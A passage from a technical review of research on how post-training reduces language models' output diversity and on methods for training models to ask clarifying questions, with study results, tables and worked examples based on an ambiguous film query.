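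One of the best-known early reports, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), mistakenly attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF". The author changed the title and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, although a commenter who had worked with both had the opposite impression.

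These were informal tests of models whose training OpenAI had barely described. The methods are also less distinct than they sound. If a developer fine-tunes only on the highest-rated samples, a single score still determines what the model learns, through the choice of data.

### Three training lines of one model family

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the checkpoints that Olmo 3's developers release after each training stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of the base model and models from three training lines that start from it.

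- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their fine-tuning data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning data came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** models, six in all, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

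The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers, using four measures:

- **Lexical diversity** counts distinct words and word sequences, with a correction for length.
- **Semantic diversity** turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and averages the distance between all pairs. Zero means that every response has the same embedding.
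- **The Vendi score** converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16.
- **Logical diversity** uses a classifier to judge whether responses imply or contradict each other. Above 1, contradictions outweigh agreements.

The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

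| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Sixteen of their responses were about as varied as two unrelated ones.

Scalar reward does not seem to cause all of the loss. The Think line had lost most of its diversity before it was trained on preference pairs or rewards. Reinforcement learning had little net effect on average, even without a KL penalty, but some individual changes were large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, just after DPO had added 21%.

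In the Instruct row, fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and this second round of fine-tuning, on broader data, raised it to 62%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the diversity score was 0.353 for the base model, 0.119 for the fine-tuned Think model and 0.327 for the fine-tuned Instruct model. Some of the regained diversity probably came from poor answers. On one set of news summaries, a judge model preferred the fine-tuned Think model's summaries to the reference ones 97% of the time, but the fine-tuned Instruct model's only 20% of the time.

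DPO removed more diversity from the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because that line had more left to lose. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, but reinforcement learning also improved them much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero model did become good at HumanEval, where 66.5% of its programs were correct, compared with 1.6% of the base model's. Its correct programs were more alike than the base model's (semantic diversity of 0.071 compared with 0.123). This is one model on one task, and the base model had few correct programs to compare, but it suggests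 that successful reinforcement learning may reduce diversity more than the 93% implies.

Scalar reward may also have caused some of the loss at fine-tuning indirectly. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. If rewards had already narrowed the range of its answers, a model that learned to copy those answers would have a narrow range too, without receiving a reward. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes a similar point about models that pick up ChatGPT's habits from text it wrote.

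The study covers one model family at one size. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their teachers, their prompts and whether the data includes reasoning, so it is unclear which difference matters. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw demonstrations from more teachers, which is sensible, but they did not test it. Low sampling temperature does not explain why the finished models are less diverse than the base model, since lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's semantic diversity by only 11%. The researchers did not try higher temperatures on the finished models.

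*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new response is after the previous ones, and found that diversity in OLMo-2-7B, from an earlier Olmo generation, fell during each of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. This partly supports Karouzos and colleagues, who also found a drop during fine-tuning but saw a small recovery during reinforcement learning in the Think line.

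### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, diversity among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so much of the loss was narrowing among correct answers.

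The researchers estimate that such narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval (a test of following formatting instructions), 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP coding exercises, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Their detailed results imply higher shares in some cases, such as 91% on IFEval and 62% on MBPP for the finished Instruct model. The share clearly depends on the task, but the exact figures are uncertain.

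If an underspecified instruction has two legitimate answers, A and B, but the checker accepts only A, this method would count the loss of B as the removal of errors.

Narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but raised the finished Think model's by 0.4. On TruthfulQA, it lowered accuracy for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

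### Contested topics and visible reasoning

The Think line's loss of semantic diversity doesn't seem specific to value-laden tasks. It lost 80% of its diversity on XSum, a set of news summaries, and 78% on PRISM, which includes questions about contested topics. It lost only 48% on WildBench, which Karouzos and colleagues class as value-laden, like PRISM. They nevertheless describe the loss on value-laden tasks as the steepest and warn that narrow training data could impose a single perspective.

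It is also unclear whether opinions disappeared. Think's logical diversity on PRISM fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, so its responses still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Instruct's logical diversity fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different positions or incoherence.

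Another possible cause was the reasoning, since a model that always works through a problem in the same way might always reach the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the Think models answer immediately. Semantic diversity barely changed on most tasks, rising from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity comes from what the model learned, and that turning off the reasoning does not undo it.

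Diversity did recover on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, so the claim that it recovered on no task is too strong. It doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the new variety may be bad summaries. Restoring diversity this way would be a poor way to get a second reading of the film query.

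### Fine-tuning can leave a model too varied

Skobelev and colleagues test whether supervised fine-tuning itself makes models too uniform. They calculate how often two independent responses match, both for a model and for the people it is supposed to imitate. If 60% of people give A and 40% give B, two people match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If the model gives A 98.3% of the time, two of its responses match with probability 0.97. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives about 1.9, and any ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform.

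Random error in fine-tuning pushes this ratio up. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that gives A 70% of the time, and half produce one that gives A 50% of the time. The average is the correct 60%, but two responses from the same model now match with an average probability of 0.54. Systematic error can push the ratio either way. For example, a model will be too varied if it starts by spreading probability over thousands of words and has not finished learning which ones fit.

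With enough data, both errors shrink. If $p$ is the distribution of people's answers, $q$ is the model's, and $C$ is the matching probability, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

So a model that learns the distribution accurately must get its spread about right. They tested this by fine-tuning four small chat models on answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too uniform, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth model's ratio started near 1, rose to 2.2 on one survey after a small amount of fine-tuning, and came back down with more data. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

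Before fine-tuning on human solutions to programming problems, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level. Some of the extra variety in the first two may have come from bugs, because the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

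However, a ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers. A model that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time would also score 1, even though users' preferences are the reverse.

Spread-out distributions are also harder to learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to mean that many next words are plausible, as after "the cat sat on the". In the paper's simplified model, storing a context with $k$ equally likely next words takes about $k$ times as much capacity as storing one with a single next word. Such contexts also need larger internal representations and take longer to learn.

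Small models trained on text with known word probabilities also made worse predictions where more words could plausibly come next, even among contexts that appeared equally often. They gave too much probability to words that should not have followed, which made their output more random than the real text.

This curse can't explain why a model settles on one reading, because the choice can be easy. The film query, for example, only requires choosing between two positions for a bracket. But the curse suggests that some of a base model's variety is error, which post-training should remove. A drop from 100% to 38% of base diversity therefore overstates the loss of useful variety.

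### Similar answers from different models

A user who keeps getting the same answer may not get a much different one by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The researchers did not identify a cause, but suggested that pretraining data, post-training and text copied from other models could all contribute.

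Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings per response. Reward models' scores correlated less with the human ratings when people considered the responses about equally good. The researchers take this as a failure to recognise equally good alternatives, which would matter when an instruction has several legitimate readings. But correlations generally fall when responses differ less in quality, so this result alone is weak evidence of such a failure.

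*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores are less alarming than they look. *Artificial Hivemind* compares them with the scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. But responses that express different ideas in answer to the same request score around 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even against this higher baseline.

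The original study also had no human comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people. Two responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for responses from two different people, and the same-model responses were more similar in all 13 languages. One person asked the same thing fifty times might also repeat themselves, but comparing a model with a population is reasonable because millions of users get their answers from the same few models.

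Models can still produce some of the missing variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to think of the metaphor that most models would choose and then pick another, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but the only inference-time change they tried was removing the reasoning. Changing the prompt may well bring back a reading that training has made rare, if the model can still produce it.

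### How much this says about readings

None of these studies counted readings. Jiang and colleagues even rewrote ambiguous requests to be clearer, so their results concern requests for which any good answer will do.

The usual measures could easily miss the loss of a reading. The two SQL queries for the film example differ by a pair of brackets, so their embeddings will be close. Suppose that two responses with the same reading are 0.10 apart on average, because the explanations around the query vary, and that two with different readings are 0.12 apart. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has an average distance of

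$$0.52 \times 0.10 + 0.48 \times 0.12 \approx 0.110$$

If the model stops giving reading B, the average distance falls to 0.10, a drop of only 9%. If it keeps both readings but words its explanations more uniformly, so that the distances shrink to 0.04 and 0.06, the average falls to about 0.05, a drop of 55%. Someone using this measure to detect lost readings would therefore be likely to miss the actual loss and flag the change in wording instead.

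Counting different words is also a poor measure of diversity, because a model could phrase one answer in many ways and never give another. In the Think line, lexical diversity on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar pattern across models, which tend to say similar things in different words.

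A better embedding does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that embedding distance failed to detect differences in approach between mathematical solutions, with both general-text and code embedding models. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) found that even embeddings designed to capture meaning can lead to different conclusions about which diversity measures work best.

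A better method would be to sort the responses by which reading of the instruction they follow, then count the groups. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two measures that come closer to this. Semantic entropy groups responses that imply one another, and the Distinct score counts groups that a classifier trained on human judgements labels as functionally different. For code, Richter and Papadakis's grouping by behaviour would work, but nobody has yet applied it stage by stage.

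The stage-by-stage results are therefore good evidence that scalar reward is not the only cause of uniform output, but much weaker evidence about when a model loses a reading. Still, the loss could plausibly happen during fine-tuning. If both teachers always apply the budget to both genres, their demonstrations contain only A, and a model that copies them will never produce B. A better reward alone could not bring B back, so the developer would first have to add it to the demonstrations.

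## Training a model to ask

A model that always answers the film query with A can usually still write B when the user says that the budget covers only the thrillers. A clarifying question gets the user to say so. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying "remains scarce in practice" despite several years of work on training and prompting models to do it. The training methods differ mainly in how they assign value to a question, which doesn't help the user until the user replies.

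### What a question is worth

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) define the value of a question as the best expected result after hearing the reply, minus the best expected result without it:

$$V(q \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid x, q, o\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid x\big]$$

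Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $q$ the question, $o$ the user's reply, and $U(y)$ the worth of response $y$ to the user.

For the film query, if the user's reply settles the reading, asking gives an expected result of 1, minus a penalty $c$ for the question. Giving A without asking has an expected result of 0.6, and giving C has 0.7, so asking beats A when $c$ is below 0.4 and C when $c$ is below 0.3. Giving A with a stated assumption is worth 0.92 if every user notices the note and a correction subtracts 0.2, so asking beats it only when $c$ is below 0.08.

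Not every unknown detail is worth asking about. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the second question matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

A vague question is also worth less than a precise one. Suppose the model asks "Could you tell me more about what you want?", a share $s$ of users make clear which reading they meant, and the rest get C. Asking is then worth $0.7 + 0.3s - c$. With a penalty of $c = 0.1$, the question is worth asking only if more than a third of users give a useful reply.

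In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have agents weigh this gain against the user's effort as they work, with no extra training. The decision to ask can then depend on the stakes, which differ between a casual game and a medical diagnosis. But this calculation needs an estimate of how common each reading is. If a system took that estimate from its own samples, and reward training had pushed A to 98.3% of them, it would value the question at 0.017 instead of 0.4 and almost never ask.

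### Why ratings of a single turn undervalue questions

When annotators label preference data, they usually compare candidates for the next turn without seeing how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that annotators therefore prefer complete but presumptuous answers to clarifying questions. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, make the same conjecture and add that annotators may not share the preferences of the people who use the chatbot.

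Even an annotator who correctly imagines the next turn may vote against the question. Suppose each annotator has one reading of the film query in mind. The 60% who mean both genres pick A, because it is right for them and a question would only delay it. The other 40% pick the question. A gets the majority, although asking would serve the whole group better if the penalty for asking is below 0.4. Asking is valuable because the model does not know which reading the user has in mind, but each annotator judges the question already knowing their own.

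The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Herlihy and colleagues used a model to classify 600 real chatbot queries and found that more than 23% were severely underspecified. GPT-4 usually answered even those directly. The study covers one finished model, now old, and doesn't show what made it behave that way.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) conclude that preference training erodes the habits people use to make sure they understand each other. They had models play the supporter in emotional-support conversations and counted the turns with questions. Follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood, fell from 20.0% of turns in a fine-tuned Mistral model to 16.0% after DPO. But clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference within the margin of error, compared with 3.1% for human supporters.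 The model asked so few clarifying questions before preference training that the rate had little room to fall.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used an existing reward model, trained on ratings of single turns, to rank several candidate questions, then trained three language models on its rankings. The final answers improved for two of the models and got slightly worse for the third, so the reward model did not reliably pick the best question. The experiment did not test how the reward model scores questions against direct answers, which is the comparison that matters here. That test would be easy to run, both on reward models and with human annotators, using requests whose readings are known.

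Preference training can also teach a model to ask questions if the preference pairs favor asking when needed. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) built pairs of conversations about bookings. In the preferred conversation, the assistant asks a needed question and completes the task, and in the other it skips the question and fails. DPO on these pairs raised task success from 25.6% to 45.7%. So if preference training does discourage questions, the cause is probably the labels rather than the algorithm.

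### Labels from the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to judge a question by how the conversation ends:

1. Take a question with several valid answers and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Sample several clarifying questions and one direct answer from the model.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each clarifying question, and let the model answer again.
4. Score each candidate by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
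5. Turn the ranking into preference pairs and train with DPO.

For the film query, one user would want the budget to apply to both genres and the other only to thrillers. Answer A satisfies one of them, so it scores 0.5. Asking "Does the budget apply to the horror films too?" lets the model satisfy both, so it scores 1. Asking "Which country are you in?" would still leave the model to guess, so it would score 0.5, tie with Answer A and lose the tiebreak.

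The researchers tested this on AmbigQA with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched the expected ones, out of 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with the existing reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
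| Always asks, then DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The method was much less successful at teaching models when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so for 56% of the queries and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the 56% were picked at random. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices.

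Some of the gain from asking is also suspect. Even on questions with only one valid answer, the best version of Llama 2 scored 38.3, compared with 25.4 for direct answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions help models recover correct answers in general. But their simulated user had the correct answer in its instructions. They discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints that a real person asking a factual question couldn't.

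The labels also encourage asking too often. Every reading gets one simulated user, however rare it is, and a question is penalised only in a tie. With a 95 to 5 split between readings, the question would still score 1 and A only 0.5. Weighted by how common each reading is, A would score 0.95, so asking would be better by only 0.05.

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT; Chen et al., 2025) also uses DPO-style training, but its preference pairs contrast actions such as asking and answering. *Let Me Clarify* describes ACT as a data-efficient way to teach a model to recognise ambiguity and ask suitable questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) points out that ACT doesn't score how much each question reveals and that its preference data can't adapt as the model changes during training.

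### Rewarding a question for what the reply reveals

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each training example needs a query, its correct answer and a label saying whether the query is ambiguous. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers, and GPT-4o plays a user whose instructions include the intended meaning. Besides a reward for the final answer, each question earns a reward for its information gain:

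$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model. Suppose that a thrillers-only user's reply raises the frozen copy's probability for the right list from 0.40 to 0.95. The gain is 0.86, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3, so the question earns 0.26. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user merely repeats the request, the probability stays at about 0.40 and the question earns nothing.

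The other addition is a bonus or penalty based on the ambiguity label. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear query or answers an ambiguous one without asking. Answering a clear query directly earns neither.

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. A typical query is for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different parts of the method. F1 measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

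| Training | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain added | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity bonus added | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both added (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

A model fine-tuned on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions never asked anything in the test, so imitating such conversations is evidently not enough to teach a model to ask. A reward for the final answer also rewards questions that improve it, but training with this reward produced few questions, probably because the model asked too few at the start for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior.

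The bonus is therefore the main reason the model asks questions, while information gain mostly improves the questions. Without the bonus, the model's questions also failed about twice as often, because it either answered its own question without waiting for the user or restated the query without asking anything.

Keeping the scoring model frozen also matters. When the model being trained scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries. All these results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

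The bonus can easily outweigh the real value of a question. With a 95 to 5 split and an "ambiguous" label, giving A would earn 0.95 on average for the answer and lose 0.3, for a total of 0.65. Asking would earn at least 1.3, so its real advantage of 0.05 would become a training advantage of at least 0.65.

The reinforcement learning version of SpeakRL rewards the model for using the right format and for asking questions that a judge model rates as relevant, specific and constructive. The reward uses no ambiguity labels or correct answers. Task success reached 46.2%, about the same as the 45.7% from DPO, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The reward has no explicit penalty for unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that this could encourage long or repetitive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user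 in the tests, so the trained model may have partly learned to suit that model.

### Hiding details on purpose

Another way to find out what a request leaves open is to remove details from a complete one. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, had a model split each one into details, and hid between 1 and 15 of them. Another model wrote a natural request from the rest. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail and wrote a description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in that description.

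If the assistant makes good use of the replies, rewarding the final description rewards the total value of its questions, so there is no need to value each question separately. Each question's value is the improvement it brings over the result before it. When these improvements are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final result minus the result from the original request.

With a simulated user who answered everything, the share of hidden details recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The number of questions was fixed during training, so nothing taught the assistant when to stop. Every training request also had something missing, so it had no practice with requests that were already clear.

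Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) apply a similar idea to software. Removing information from bug reports cut a coding agent's success from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated that error details such as stack traces mattered most, though with wide uncertainty. They also looked at which questions a user could answer. For example, a user can share a stack trace but usually can't say what the middleware execution order is.

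These findings became the reward for CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes all its questions before the coding agent starts. The reward is the average of four scores:

- how few questions ask for something already in the report;
- how few are generic or repeat one another;
- how many have an answer in the complete report;
- how important the requested kind of information is for solving the task.

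A set of questions that does badly on either of the first two gets no reward, so the model can't score well by asking things that are easy to answer because the user has already said them.

On 250 bug reports, the agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the complete report. It solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). The two results are effectively equal, differing by three reports, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

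Only about 37% of each model's questions were about information missing from the shortened report but present in the complete one. CLARITI therefore still asked almost two useless questions per report, compared with just over three for GPT-5.

Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and a smaller OpenAI model with a share of 33.9% still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the tasks.

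### A price for each question

None of these rewards includes an adjustable price for the user's time. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put prices in both the prompt and the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

The model can answer directly, ask a question, or list several answers. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, $\alpha$ is the penalty for each question, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each word.

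In the film query, suppose C is 30 words longer than A and contains the right list for everyone. If we don't count the words that all the answers share, A scores 60, C scores $100 - 30\beta$ and asking scores $100 - \alpha$. At $\beta = 1$, C scores 70, as before, and asking is better if $\alpha$ is below 30. On a voice assistant, where long answers are tedious, $\beta$ might be 2. C then scores only 40, which is less than A, so the choice is between asking and giving A.

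Berant and colleagues trained the model on conversations with a simulated user, varying the penalty for asking a question. Fine-tuning on the conversations with the highest reward would teach the model to guess, because a guess that happens to be right earns full reward and avoids the penalty. They therefore averaged the reward for each course of action over all readings, picked the one with the highest average, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed it.

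On AmbigQA, the trained model, based on Gemma 2 9B, asked questions less often as the penalty for asking rose. It asked in 55% of conversations with no penalty, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only told the penalty in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, going from 34% to 22%, so newer models may need less training for this.

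The model's choices on individual queries were less reliable than one would expect from the averages. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC.

This is the only one of these training methods that lets a developer set $c$ directly, but someone still has to choose its value. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that to future work. They treat all readings as equally common during training, so the model will overvalue questions about rare readings, as it would if trained on Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels.

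### Over-asking and the need for ambiguity labels

CIGAsk asks a question on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Because only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, even the lower rate can produce many unnecessary questions. The last column of the table estimates how many of a model's questions would be about clear queries, given that mix.

| Method and base model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Questions wasted on clear queries |
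|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 26% | 61% |
| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 81% | 3% | 17% |
| CIGAsk, Zephyr-7B | 71% | 4% | 24% |
| Berant and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 21% | 72% |

The last row averages over several penalties for asking, including zero, so it overstates how often that model would ask under a realistic penalty. One base model trained with CIGAsk wasted most of its questions, while another trained with the same settings wasted few, so a developer can't assume that a good result on one model will carry over to another.

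Needless questions can also make answers worse. When Berant and colleagues forced an untrained model to ask every time, its accuracy on clear queries fell from 71.5 to 68.9 on PACIFIC and from 35.6 to 31.9 on AmbigQA. These scores don't include any penalty for asking.

CIGAsk may ask too few questions on NQ Open, a set of real search queries that it was not trained on. It asked for clarification on only 9.4% of them. Li and colleagues consider this suitably conservative, but Zhang, Knox and Choi report that AmbigQA's annotators found about 56% of the queries in this collection ambiguous. If those labels are right, CIGAsk failed to ask about most of the ambiguous queries.

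The labels are open to dispute. Berant and colleagues found readings in AmbigQA that no one would plausibly intend, and removed queries where a model disagreed with the human label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CIGAsk reflects its annotators' idea of what is ambiguous and may work less well for people who phrase things differently.

One suggestion for data without labels is to estimate ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers vary. This would miss many of the most important cases, because finished models often follow the same reading in every sample. A base model's answers usually vary more, so it is a better model to sample from. Zhang, Knox and Choi built one set of example questions from answers that people had annotated and another from answers sampled from the base version of Llama 2. After preference training, the second set gave better results for all three language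 models, though the gain was small for Gemma.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these methods train on simulated users, whose replies affect what the model learns. CLARITI instead uses a judge model to score questions without any replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, only one of the eight replies they checked matched the meaning given in the model's instructions. The assistant trained with it asked clarifying questions for 46% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% with GPT-4o. With a 7-billion-parameter model, all eight replies matched and the results were almost the same as with GPT-4o, so the simulated user needs to be competent but not especially powerful.

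A competent simulated user can still be unrealistic, because it always has access to the intended meaning and usually answers every question. Pranav M R and colleagues tried training an assistant with a simulated user who might stop at any point, but this didn't help. When tested with impatient simulated users, that assistant recovered 65.9% of hidden details, compared with 69.1% for an assistant trained with patient ones.

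They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a picture, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person worked with both the trained assistant and the original model.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
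| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the picture, so what the assistant learned from simulated users carried over to real ones. Its questions were longer and needed longer answers, so asking fewer of them did not reduce the total amount of text. The gain in similarity, measured with embeddings, roughly doubled but was small in both cases, and it does not measure whether people liked the result more.

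The study tests what to ask but not when to ask, because the assistant asked a question on every turn and the participant decided when to stop. Participants could also see the target picture, so they could look up any answer. Someone who wants a picture for a real purpose may have no opinion about a detail such as the table until the assistant asks, and may not want to form one, like the "vague requesters" among users of coding agents.

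Real users may not have the information a model asks for. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the complete bug report contains the answer, and acknowledge that a real user might know more or less than the report does. A model trained on this measure could learn to ask for a stack trace that an experienced developer can supply in seconds but a beginner doesn't know how to find.

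### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that works overnight may get no reply for hours. The simulated users in these methods reply at once or end the conversation, so the training does not cover waiting. In *AM-Bench*, agents with unclear goals completed far fewer tasks, partly because they paused to request information.

Suppose someone will answer the film question in time with probability $a$, and the agent gives C if nobody does. Asking is then worth $a + 0.7(1-a) - c$, which beats giving C straight away only if $c$ is below $0.3a$. If the chance of a reply is 20%, asking is worthwhile only if $c$, which includes the delay, is below 0.06. The agent can reduce $c$ by sending the question and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

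Training a model to ask questions helps it little when no user is available to answer them. When Pranav M R and colleagues allowed no questions, the original model recovered 14.8% of hidden details, the assistant trained with patient users recovered 13.6%, and the one trained with impatient users recovered 18.2%. An agent that cannot ask has to state its assumption or cover both readings in its answer.

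## Giving several readings in one response

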